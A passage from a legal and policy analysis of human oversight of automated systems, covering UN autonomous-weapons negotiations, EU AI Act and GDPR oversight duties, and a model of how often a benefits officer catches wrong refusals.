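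In that session the chair's proposed wording dropped the limit on the number of engagements, since the "scale of operation" already covered it. The ICRC, Nigeria and Norway wanted the limit restored, while Denmark welcomed the deletion. China wanted to keep only the types of target and drop the references to scale, duration and area, because different battles call for different measures. Norway's reason is the most relevant to access, because if a weapon must get fresh authorisation after, say, three attacks, someone has an occasion to check what it hit and what has changed since launch. Like the other limits, this one keeps a weapon from operating beyond what the commander knows, but it can also add to her knowledge. The chair didn't mention which side had prevailed when he later summarised the adopted report.

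### Whether a judgment before launch is enough

The chair also reversed the phrase "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". People could exercise control directly or indirectly, as long as they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that using the weapon would comply with the law. Earlier in the talks, he had raised the underlying question of whether the law always requires human judgment while a weapon selects and attacks its targets, or whether people can exercise it beforehand (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*).

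Pakistan's delegate objected that, under the new wording, a state could meet the requirement by determining in good faith that a weapon would comply, regardless of its ability to restrain the weapon afterwards. He distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. A diligent commander who can't affect what her weapon does has shown care but has no capacity. In terms of the five conditions, she may meet the other four and still lack power to act.

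Norway argued that a judgment before launch is sometimes enough, but not always, because the law of war requires attackers to take constant care and so to reassess an attack when circumstances change. Ireland proposed that people should remain able to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a human probably couldn't intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon has a point after which nobody can call off the attack, although an autonomous weapon might be able to abort it itself.

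Norway answered that Ireland's wording didn't require constant control. It said that if the law requires a judgment at a certain moment, people must be able to apply that judgment to the weapon at that moment. This meets most of Singapore's objection, because nobody can be obliged to make a judgment when there is too little time to make one. A stop button in a system that fast would give the operator little more than formal authority. The judgment that matters in missile defence is whether to switch the system on at all, given which aircraft are nearby, and people may have hours to make it.

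Israel went further in the other direction, objecting to wording that might require a human determination for each specific use. It wanted measures taken before use to count, such as design, operational parameters and mission planning. These measures do matter, since a badly designed weapon is hard to control later. But if they were enough by themselves, nobody would have to know much about the place where a particular weapon was about to be used. The ICRC took a position between these views, agreeing that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon but holding that humans must control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack.

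### From understanding to the possibility of understanding

The July 2026 draft had also contained a clause requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, according to the ICRC, which wanted to keep it. Predictability and reliability help a commander before an attack, because she can't anticipate the effects of a weapon that behaves erratically. Explainability supports comprehension by letting people find out why the weapon did something. The United Kingdom described traceability as the ability to reconstruct the data and decision logic behind a system's output, which is mostly useful after an attack, for example in an investigation.

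Delegations disagreed about this clause on the third day of the final session, according to the United Nations transcript. Spain called predictability, explainability and traceability cornerstones of compliance. Australia and Singapore wanted to add "adequately" or "sufficiently", since no weapon is perfectly predictable. The United Kingdom suggested dropping "traceable" and requiring that the system's behaviour be explainable to the people who make decisions about its development and use. This proposal was useful because a log that takes an engineer a week to interpret is explainable in some sense, but doesn't help a commander who needs the explanation that evening.

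Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, which took part as observers, thought the group could drop the clause if necessary because the rest of the draft already covered most of its substance. In their view, the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate in effect required predictability, and the requirement that people understand a weapon's expected use and anticipated effects covered explainability. Only traceability had little support elsewhere in the draft, so they proposed a sentence asking states to keep operational logs.

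The next morning the chair presented a revised draft that changed the requirement of understanding on which this argument relied. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that an understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text would instead ensure that the weapon's use and effects "can be understood". He called this a small amendment. In this report's terms, it replaces a requirement of effective access with one much closer to formal access. The December wording said that states should ensure that people understand the weapon's capabilities and limitations, whereas a clear manual might satisfy the new wording even if no commander had read it.

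Armed forces routinely examine pilots and gunners before letting them use a weapon, and a text could require the same here, although the chair was right that no government can guarantee what an officer understands. The phrase "can be understood" also doesn't specify who must be able to understand, or how much time they have to do so.

The experts adopted their report on the night of 4–5 September. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it separately from the July draft and the revised draft of 3 September. According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted version no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, or the design and development of weapons. Human Rights Watch attributes the weakening of the text to certain states, including Russia and the United States, which insisted on changing widely supported provisions.

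The following week, the chair presented the adopted report to a preparatory meeting, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. By his account, the report still requires control and human judgment, with measures for exercising them, and still requires that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. If both accounts are right, the report lost explainability as a separate requirement, and the provision that was supposed to make up for that loss had become weaker two days earlier.

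Human Rights Watch says the report's legal scope was narrowed to international humanitarian law alone, whereas the chair spoke of international law applicable in armed conflict. Some delegations took that phrase to cover more than humanitarian law. Norway, for instance, thought it would include human rights law wherever that applies in war.

### The case for strict wording and the case for flexibility

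The ICRC argued before the final session that the detail in the July draft must not be lost, because it gave practical guidance on how people should exercise judgment and control. With a list of measures, a commander does not have to work out for herself what a general duty to comply with the law requires her to know, and outsiders have something to check. Austria warned that without legal clarity, national approaches and interpretations would multiply and might undermine the law.

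Small differences in wording matter to this side. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted the word "human" attached to both "judgment" and "control". Pakistan explained in the same debate that if only the judgment is called human, a reader might conclude that a machine can supply the control. Bangladesh objected to phrases such as "can limit" and "inter alia", which it thought risked making safeguards optional. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asked the experts to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations" from the part of the rolling text on testing, training and automation bias. The coalition wanted those measures to be legal obligations themselves.

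Russia holds that existing law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that there is no convincing case for new restrictions. Its delegate told the United Nations preparatory meeting that human control over these weapons matters for compliance, but that each state should choose the form and method. He also argued that the weapons could reduce some of the harm of war. The United States likewise opposes new binding rules because it considers existing law sufficient, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint.

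Türkiye joined the consensus on the report only on the understanding, which its delegate read into the United Nations record, that the report's references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control at every phase. Türkiye also understood the word "must" in the text to restate obligations each state already has. On that reading, the same sentence would require less of a state with fewer treaty obligations.

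The best argument for flexibility is that weapons and situations differ widely. A rule strict enough for a drone over a town would prevent a warship from defending itself, and a rule that let the warship defend itself would permit almost anything over the town. Canada similarly argued that the people using a weapon have to judge how much control a situation requires and whether to exercise it directly or indirectly. But this argument is strongest against requiring constant control, which neither Norway nor the ICRC asked for. It is weaker against requiring commanders to be able to predict their weapons' effects, because they need that ability on a ship as well as over a town.

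Existing law arguably requires predictability too. Utrecht University argued that nobody can judge whether harm to civilians will be proportionate without being able to foresee it. If that is right, a state that already complies with the law would give up little by accepting the word "predictable". A more serious objection is that nobody has agreed how much predictability is enough. Adding "adequately", as several states suggested, makes the requirement easier to accept but doesn't answer that question.

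According to Israel's account in the United Nations debate, the Americans also proposed that people should weigh the relevant factors in good faith on the information reasonably available at the time. Commanders have to act on incomplete information, and it would be unfair to judge them by what emerged later. But "available" can mean that a report was somewhere in the system or that the commander had a realistic chance to read it. If she had two minutes to read three hundred pages, she would be judged on everything in them under the first meaning and on almost nothing under the second. A state could use the second meaning to excuse a commander whose superiors had left her too little time. The wording therefore needs a separate duty to give commanders enough time and staff, and neither the December draft nor this proposal contained one.

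### Two more years of talks

In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, ahead of the treaty members' review conference in November 2026. By September, 76 states had supported negotiations. Of these, 70 were treaty members, a majority of the membership, but the members decide by consensus, so a majority isn't enough to adopt the mandate.

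The conference ended early on 21 November with a two-year mandate. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group is to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that members settled on "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. It urged states to act on a resolution that a UN General Assembly committee had approved the month before, in which 163 states called for negotiating an instrument.

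The experts can therefore still restore what they removed in September, or add a requirement of time, which the December draft never had. The table compares what each text expressly requires. Its last row is based on descriptions of the adopted report by its chair and by Human Rights Watch.

| Text | Availability | Time | Comprehension | Expertise | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 (2013) | Target area, reasons for the target, effects | None | None | None | Operator starts each attack |
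| Horowitz and Scharre (2015) | Enough to ensure lawfulness | No minimum | Informed, conscious decision | Training | Effective control through design and testing |
| Roff and Moyes (2016) | Technology, context and intended outcome | Timely action, but no minimum for thought | Transparent technology | None | Timely intervention |
| Sharkey (2018) | Full awareness of the target area | Enough to deliberate on a specific attack | Active mental participation | None | Rapid suspension |
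| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | System status | No minimum for review | Interface that trained operators readily understand | Training for commanders and operators | Procedures to switch functions on and off |
| GGE on LAWS, December 2025 | No specific information on the target | Timely deactivation only | Anticipated effects, capabilities and limitations, understandable interfaces | Training for the chain of command and operators | Limits before launch, deactivation or self-destruction |
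| Adopted report, September 2026, according to its chair (United Nations) and Human Rights Watch | Not described | Not described | Use and effects "can be understood"; explainability removed | Not described | Control and human judgment, with measures for exercising them |

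## What European Union law asks of a human overseer

The oversight rules in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that normally count as high-risk, including deciding whether people are eligible for public benefits, so the Act covers the benefits officer if she works in a member state. It does not cover the commander who has to anticipate what an autonomous weapon will attack, because it exempts AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes.

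A provider can take a listed system out of the high-risk category by concluding that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human's decision. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that the provider decides this itself, before any authority has reviewed the system. They add that people may over-rely even on a system that is only meant to support them. Providers of benefits systems can probably use this exemption less often, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people, which means automatically evaluating them using their personal data. A tool that assesses claims from personal files probably does this.

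The oversight rules don't bind anyone yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. According to the preamble, technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. If a type of system is on the market before the relevant date, it can stay there without new duties until its design changes significantly. For systems meant for public authorities, the 2024 text of the Act set a final deadline of 2 August 2030. An agency that installs its tool in November 2027 might therefore have almost three years before the oversight rules affect it.

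### What the provider has to build

The Act divides duties between the provider and the deployer of a system, both defined in Article 3, which is reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The provider develops the system, or has somebody develop it, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses it. If a software company sells the tool to the benefits agency, the company is the provider and the agency is the deployer. The officer is neither, so the duties concerning her fall on the company and the agency.

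Article 14, on human oversight, binds the provider. In the July 2026 text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the first paragraph requires systems to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The Act doesn't define "effectively", but under 14(2), oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Sterz and colleagues likewise tie effectiveness to reducing risk.

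Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law requires a provider's oversight measures to be effective, so a provider can't just supply the means of oversight and leave it to the customer how overseers use them. Otherwise, they argue, the requirement would be meaningless, because nobody would have to assess whether the measures worked. This reading is reasonable, though no court has tested it.

The purpose in 14(2) also covers misuse that the provider can reasonably foresee. Suppose the instructions tell officers to examine every recommendation, but the provider knows the agency bought the tool to get through 1,200 cases a day. The provider can arguably foresee that officers will approve recommendations without reading them. If so, it would have to design against this, for example by requiring an officer to open the documents behind a refusal before approving it.

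### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

Article 14(4) lists what the system, as delivered, must enable the people assigned to oversight to do.

| Point | Ability | Nearest condition of effective access | What the officer could still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Comprehension, and availability of facts about the system | Any sign that this claim is one of the errors |
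| (b) | Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output | Comprehension | Time to act on that awareness |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Comprehension | Enough benefits law to judge whether the output is right |
| (d) | Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output | Power to act | A reason to override, if she never reaches page 41 |
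| (e) | Intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely | Power to act | A way to notice the fault |

The list is mainly about the system. It would require the provider to make clear what the 0.82 next to a recommendation means, but it doesn't mention the claimant's file, so the mailroom's failure to scan a doctor's letter would not breach it.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal would have required that overseers be able to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations. The Parliament proposed "sufficiently understand" in 2023, and the final text requires that they be able to "properly understand" only the "relevant" capacities and limitations. Nobody fully understands a large neural network, including its developers, so the original wording would have kept such systems out of high-risk uses if authorities had taken it literally. "Properly" makes the required understanding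 depend on the job. The officer needs to know that the system handles claims involving illness badly, but not how it represents a sentence. The drawback is that a provider can dispute how much understanding the job requires.

The final text also dropped the words "as soon as possible" from the proposal's requirement that overseers be able to detect and address anomalies. The proposal was less strict than it sounds, however, because, like the final text, it required only that the oversight measures "enable" people to understand, not that they actually understand.

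It is unclear what a provider must do to enable an overseer to interpret an output. The provider could explain what 0.82 means beside the number, where a benefits officer will see it, or only on page 90 of a manual, where a determined officer can find it, and could claim that either is enough. Still, the wording is stricter than the phrase "can be understood" in the UN weapons talks, because it specifies who must be able to understand. A manual that only engineers could follow would not be enough for a benefits officer.

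The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so a tool that makes a recommendation only when somebody asks for one has little need for an emergency stop. The phrase doesn't settle what the provider should weigh, for example whether the expense of having 84 officers read every file can justify less thorough oversight when a claimant could lose his only income. For most uses in Annex III, including benefits, the provider does this weighing itself, because the Act lets it assess its own compliance without an outside inspector. A public authority may disagree later, when the system is already in use.

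Point (b) is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, as far as Laux and Ruschemeier know. The Commission included automation bias in its 2021 draft, and an opinion of the Parliament mentioned experiments on it, but Laux and Ruschemeier found little to explain why the Act names only this bias. They worry that this focus could lead providers to overcorrect. If a system constantly warned that its output might be wrong, the officer might refuse a claim that the system had correctly recommended paying. They suggest that the choice of this bias could reflect a preference for human autonomy, even if that means some human error.

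They also argue that the duty falls on the wrong body, or on only one of the bodies that should bear it. In the psychological research they review, over-reliance depends on tiredness, workload, training and accountability as well as screen design. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, and the agency controls most of the rest, yet only the article on providers' duties mentions automation bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will simply display a warning. This may change little, since warnings didn't stop clinicians from following wrong advice on chest X-rays.

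### Two people for one identification

The strictest rule in Article 14 covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a surveillance camera to a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Enabling people to check is therefore not enough, because the checks must have taken place for every identification. Article 12 also requires the system's logs to record who verified the result and when each use of the system began and ended, so an inspector can examine these records afterwards.

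How much the second person adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms one false match in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one false match in 25. But if the wrong man closely resembles the suspect, the resemblance may mislead both, and the second check adds almost nothing. The second check can also add almost nothing if the second person sees that the first has approved the match. The word "separately" in the Act may rule out showing the second person that approval, but the Act sets no minimum time for either check.

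The EU or a member state can by law exempt police, migration, border control and asylum authorities from the requirement for two checks if it considers that requirement disproportionate. These authorities are probably the main users of remote identification, so the exemption could cover much of the use that the rule was meant to control.

### What the agency owes its officer

Article 13 requires the provider to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply concise, complete, correct and clear instructions that cover the system's accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. But the provider owes all this to the deployer. If an agency filed the instructions with its legal department, the officer would have formal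 access to them at best.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the agency's own duties. The agency must take measures to follow the instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under Article 26(2), it must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to *Deployer obligations*, from the Austrian regulator RTR, providers are responsible for the basic oversight tools, and deployers then have to assign suitable people.

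Article 26(2) is stricter than Article 14(4) in one respect, because the agency has to choose an officer who is competent, whereas the provider only has to enable the officer to understand the system. A recruit who doesn't know about the exception for people who leave their jobs because of illness arguably isn't competent to check these claims, however many courses the agency has offered her. An officer arguably lacks authority if supervisors routinely reverse her overrides. But the article concerns the person rather than each check, so a specialist who approves a file without reading it still counts as competent.

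Laux and Ruschemeier propose reading Article 26(2) together with Article 14, so that deployers must also counter automation bias as far as they control its causes. They call this reading only plausible, because Article 26(2) doesn't mention automation bias.

Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. From February 2025 it required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since the 2026 amendment, they only have to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and they needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. One reason the European Union gave for the change was the burden on smaller companies. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls the new version an "obligation of means", a duty to make an effort rather than to achieve a result.

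This shouldn't excuse an agency that assigns an incompetent overseer to a high-risk system, because Article 26(2) still requires competence. But Article 26(2) won't apply to the benefits agency before December 2027. Until then, Article 4 is the only one of these provisions that binds the agency, and a general course on AI could satisfy Article 4 without teaching the officer any benefits law.

### Time per case and proof of understanding

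None of these articles sets a minimum time per case, although the legislators set numerical requirements elsewhere. Two people must check a face match, logs must be kept for at least six months, and certain police searches must be authorised within 48 hours. Article 26(3) also protects the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, most obviously its staff, when it implements the provider's oversight measures.

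A duty to allow enough time could still follow from the Act's general wording. Under Article 14(4)(d), the officer must be able to decide "in any particular situation" to disregard an output, which she can hardly do without time to consider the situation. Time could also be part of the "necessary support" in Article 26(2). Melanie Fink, in a chapter on Article 14 summarised by Leiden University (2026), identifies three markers of effective oversight: the overseer's authority, her understanding of the system and her working environment. Workload would fit most naturally under environment. Fink also warns against assuming that a human in the loop by itself makes decisions safer or fairer.

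On this reading, the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly averaged per claim would surely be too little. Three minutes may be plenty for a short claim with one disputed fact, but it is too little for a sixty-page claim. The Act gives inspectors no minimum time to apply, and a single minimum for every system would make little sense.

Under Article 14(3), the provider may specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, so its instructions could state that an officer needs 25 minutes to check a sixty-page file. The agency would then have to take appropriate measures to follow that instruction, and its freedom to organise its resources probably wouldn't allow it to give the officer only three minutes. But the provider has little reason to include such an instruction, because the agency is buying the tool to save time.

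No provision requires proof that an overseer understood a particular case either, and such proof would be hard to obtain. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss this difficulty for awareness of automation bias. Courts do infer other inner states, such as intent in criminal law, but one wrong approval doesn't show automation bias, since careful people also make mistakes. A claimant would need evidence from many decisions. Repeating the office's decisions as an experiment would probably cost too much, and a standard test for this bias may never be reliable enough for a court.

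They conclude that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now. An expert could look at what the agency told its overseers and at the time stamps on their decisions. If the records showed that ten officers approved 1,100 sixty-page files in a day at a minute each, her task would be easy. But the logs may not show this. The agency has to keep the logs that the system generates automatically, and these might show when it produced a recommendation but not which pages the officer opened.

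People may also disagree about whether the overseer made the wrong decision. Laux and Ruschemeier take an example from earlier research, in which the provider of a hiring tool treats a selection rate below 80% of another group's as a sign of unfairness. The tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interviews, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. This is unfair by the provider's measure, but the agency might reasonably disagree, because inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer has to follow EU non-discrimination law, which relies more on context than on such statistics. If she approves the list, nobody can show that automation bias misled her until they settle whether the list was unfair.

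This uncertainty could be expensive, because providers and deployers that break these duties risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far such fines apply to its own public authorities, so the benefits agency may face a smaller fine or none.

### An unfinished standard

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they turn the Act's requirements into technical specifications and help providers demonstrate that they comply. Once the EU has published the reference of such a standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers.

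The standard on human oversight is late. In February 2026, VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) still described it as planned for Part 1 of the European standard EN 18229. By May, the draft of Part 1 listed in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covered logging, and oversight now has its own Part 3. The German standards body published the draft of Part 3 on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. If the consultation among the national members is positive, an exceptional rule described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows the standard to skip the usual formal vote. Comments from the consultation would then have to wait for the next version.

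The draft in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covers several matters for which the Act has no detailed rules. It has sections on the "reaction timeframe", on overload, and on situations in which it is technically impossible for a human to intervene in real time. Its measures fall into three categories: continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review. For biometric identification, it also covers how to keep reviewers independent of each other and how to prevent the system from passing on unreviewed matches.

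There is also a section on testing for automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier had expected cost to make standards bodies reluctant to require experiments for every high-risk system, and proposed that the standard at least refer to current research on how people work with AI. It is still unclear what a test would involve. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers options from simple checklists to costly experiments.

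Rules on reaction time wouldn't necessarily give the officer time to read, because the term could mean how quickly she must press a button before harm occurs. That matters more for a machine than for a benefits claim. According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard is intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It can't make the agency hire more officers, but it covers how providers specify measures for deployers, so it could require providers to state what workload their systems assume.

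### When a human decision counts as automated

The benefits agency already has to comply with another law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as refusing a benefit does. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards.

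The AI Act's rules are written for a system that a human oversees, and they set out what she needs. Article 22 of the GDPR concerns whether she contributed enough for the decision to count as hers. If she didn't, the agency needs one of the article's exceptions. The duty to comply falls on the agency as the controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data. The agency also sets the three-minute limit, so it is responsible under the GDPR for how the lack of time affects her contribution.

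Article 22 doesn't specify how much a human must contribute. The EU's data protection authorities addressed this in guidelines issued in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, a controller can't avoid the article by inventing a human role. Oversight must be meaningful, not just a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

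That last requirement comes closer than anything in the AI Act to making overseers spend time on each case. An officer who stops on page 6 can't have considered a letter on page 41. But courts don't have to follow the guidelines, and an agency might argue that the system's summary contained all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice of the European Union approached the question differently in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to someone with a poor SCHUFA score, who then asked SCHUFA to explain it. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied a score and its customers made the decisions.

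The Court held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led lenders to refuse a consumer loan almost every time. The Court ruled this way partly because applicants would otherwise lack access to information. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, but a lender generally doesn't know how the score was calculated. SCHUFA, which did know, would have had no duty to explain it.

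Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can count as automated even if the person responsible for it has the formal and substantive power to decide. The provider and the agency could therefore do everything the AI Act requires against automation bias, and the decisions could still count as automated under the GDPR. In 2021 the EU's data protection authorities suggested that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for Article 22 of the GDPR, but if Laux and Ruschemeier are right, oversight that satisfies the AI Act doesn't guarantee it.

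However, the judgment may not apply to the benefits office. SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, whereas the agency both runs the tool and employs the officer, so a claimant can ask one body about both steps. The agency could argue that the Court was closing a gap that arises only when separate bodies handle the two steps. But it would be odd if a lender could avoid Article 22 by calculating the scores itself.

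The Court also set no threshold for "draws strongly". A high rate of agreement alone doesn't show that an officer draws strongly on a system's recommendations, because an officer who checks every file perfectly would also agree 95% of the time with a system that is right 95% of the time. Better evidence is what she does when the file and the recommendation conflict. Outsiders rarely have such evidence, and Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible to prove from outside that a human really made a decision.

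Article 22 may change. The Commission proposed rewording it in November 2025 as part of a package of amendments to digital laws. Governments were due to vote on the package on 29 June 2026 but delayed the vote because they disagreed about the package's content, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### Whether a formula is an explanation

When a decision is automated in this sense, Article 15 of the GDPR entitles the person concerned to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found her not creditworthy enough. She asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, how it had reached its result.

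The Court held that a company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. The company can't meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation. The Court added that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

The benefits agency might tell the man who resigned that the system would have recommended payment if his file had recorded his illness. This explanation is better evidence than the system's own written reasons because it comes from running the system again on a changed file. It would probably also help most people more than a formula, which didn't help people correct the model's mistake in the experiment on apartment prices.

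A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The formula can therefore be useful in these cases to somebody with the expertise and time to examine it.

The judgment protects the person whose data the company used, but it gives the officer no rights. A claimant could receive a clear explanation after the refusal even though the officer who approved it saw only the figure 0.82. The claimant's right to an explanation is also secure only if the decision was automated, so the agency may be able to deny it by showing that the officer really decided. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap by entitling people to a clear and meaningful explanation of the part that a high-risk system played in certain decisions about them, and of the main elements of the decision.

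### The officer with three minutes

Suppose the agency introduces the tool in 2028, when the AI Act's oversight rules apply to it. The officer knows benefits law and is allowed to overrule the system. The provider has explained what the 0.82 means and warned her about automation bias. She refuses the man's claim after three minutes, without reading the doctor's letter on page 41.

| Condition | AI Act | GDPR, with the regulators' guidelines | The officer |
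|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Information about the system | All the relevant data | Has the complete file |
| Time | None expressly, perhaps as "support" | Implied by the duty to consider the data | Reaches page 6 |
| Comprehension | "Properly understand" and "correctly interpret" | Implied by competence | Understands the output |
| Expertise | Competence and training | Competence to change the decision | Knows the exception for illness |
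| Power to act | Override, stop button and authority | Authority to change the decision | May overrule the system |

Under the AI Act, the provider and the agency could both show that they followed nearly every specific requirement. The man would have to rely on the general requirements and argue that oversight that stops on page 6 isn't effective, or that the agency failed to give the officer the necessary support. He might well be right, but the agency would reply that the Act leaves staffing to the deployer.

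His argument under the GDPR is stronger. The officer did not consider all the relevant data, and if she nearly always follows the system on files she hasn't read, she draws strongly on its recommendations. The refusal would then probably count as automated. Unless national law authorises automated refusals and provides safeguards, the agency would have broken Article 22.

The two laws differ even more if the refusal letter goes out automatically after three minutes unless the officer stops it. The AI Act doesn't forbid this arrangement, and a working stop button is one of its requirements. But if the officer never opened the file, the agency could hardly claim under the GDPR that a human made the decision.

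An agency could avoid the problem by hiring enough officers to read the files. It could also ask the legislature to authorise automated refusals and let claimants request a human review afterwards. This would be much cheaper, because many claimants never appeal. Neither law sets a minimum time for that review.

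## Testing whether access is effective, and improving it

An agency could prove that its officer has the complete file, good training and the authority to overrule the system, and still not know how many wrong refusals she stops. To find out, it has to test her on claims whose right answers it already knows. She can score surprisingly poorly even in an office with no obvious serious problems.

### Four steps to stopping an error

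The officer stops a wrong refusal only if four things go right. The record must contain the evidence of the mistake, she must read it in time, she must judge it correctly, and she must act on that judgment in a way that changes the outcome. The probability that she stops the error is therefore:

P(in the record) × P(read in time, if in the record) × P(judged correctly, if read) × P(acted on, if judged correctly)

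Comprehension and expertise both affect whether she judges the evidence correctly. The other factors correspond to availability, time and power to act.

Suppose the probabilities are 0.95, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Out of 100 wrong refusals, the record contains the evidence for 95. The officer reads it in 57 cases, recognises the mistake in about 40 and stops about 32. About 68 wrong refusals therefore get through, even though the records are nearly complete and no step fails more than 40% of the time.

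| Factor | Now | Errors stopped if it rises by 0.05 | Errors stopped if it becomes perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the record | 0.95 | 33.6% | 33.6% |
| Read in time | 0.6 | 34.6% | 53.2% |
| Judged correctly | 0.7 | 34.2% | 45.6% |
| Acted on | 0.8 | 33.9% | 39.9% |

A perfect archive would stop fewer than two more errors in every hundred, whereas enough time to read every file would stop 21 more. An improvement of a given size stops the most errors when it is made to the weakest factor, but some improvements may take more resources than others. Reading every file would take 84 officers instead of ten. Telling supervisors to stop restoring the system's recommendations would take almost no resources and could stop up to eight more errors in a hundred, so the agency should probably do that first.

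A change can also improve one factor and worsen another. If the agency completes the record by adding so many documents that officers reach the relevant page only half the time, the share of errors they stop falls from 32% to 28%.

The agency also has to measure each factor on the right cases. Suppose one officer reads the evidence in 90% of cases and judges it correctly in 90% of those, while her colleague's rates are 30% and 50%. Together they read the evidence and judge it correctly 48% of the time, the average of 81% and 15%. Multiplying their average rates, 60% and 70%, gives only 42%, because it ignores the fact that the officer who reads the evidence more often also judges it more accurately.

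A checklist would miss all of this, because an officer who stops one error in three could still satisfy every item. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) gives example items, such as whether the overseer knows she tends to overtrust AI outputs, has had adequate training and has a stop button.

### A score that adds

Some frameworks add scores for different aspects of control instead of multiplying probabilities. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, propose such a score for software that a state lets choose its own targets and attacks. They rate from 0 to 1 how well the state understands the weapon (U), can predict its actions (P), can override it (O), has time to intervene (T) and can audit it afterwards (A). The total is:

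0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A

A weapon that nobody can override, but that is perfect in every other respect, scores 0.70. The highest score among the eleven real operations that Nayak and colleagues assessed was 0.66.

Whether 0.70 is enough depends on the target. If π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian, the pass mark is 0.7π + 0.28. When π is 0.85, the pass mark is 0.875 and the weapon fails. But for any π below 0.60, the pass mark is below 0.70 and the weapon passes even though nobody can stop it.

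Nayak and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the total can mislead, and ask for each component to be checked separately. That check would catch this weapon, because their reference value for override is about 0.93. However, they also propose a treaty clause that would let a state escape responsibility for harm if two conditions are met, and the condition about human control mentions only the total.

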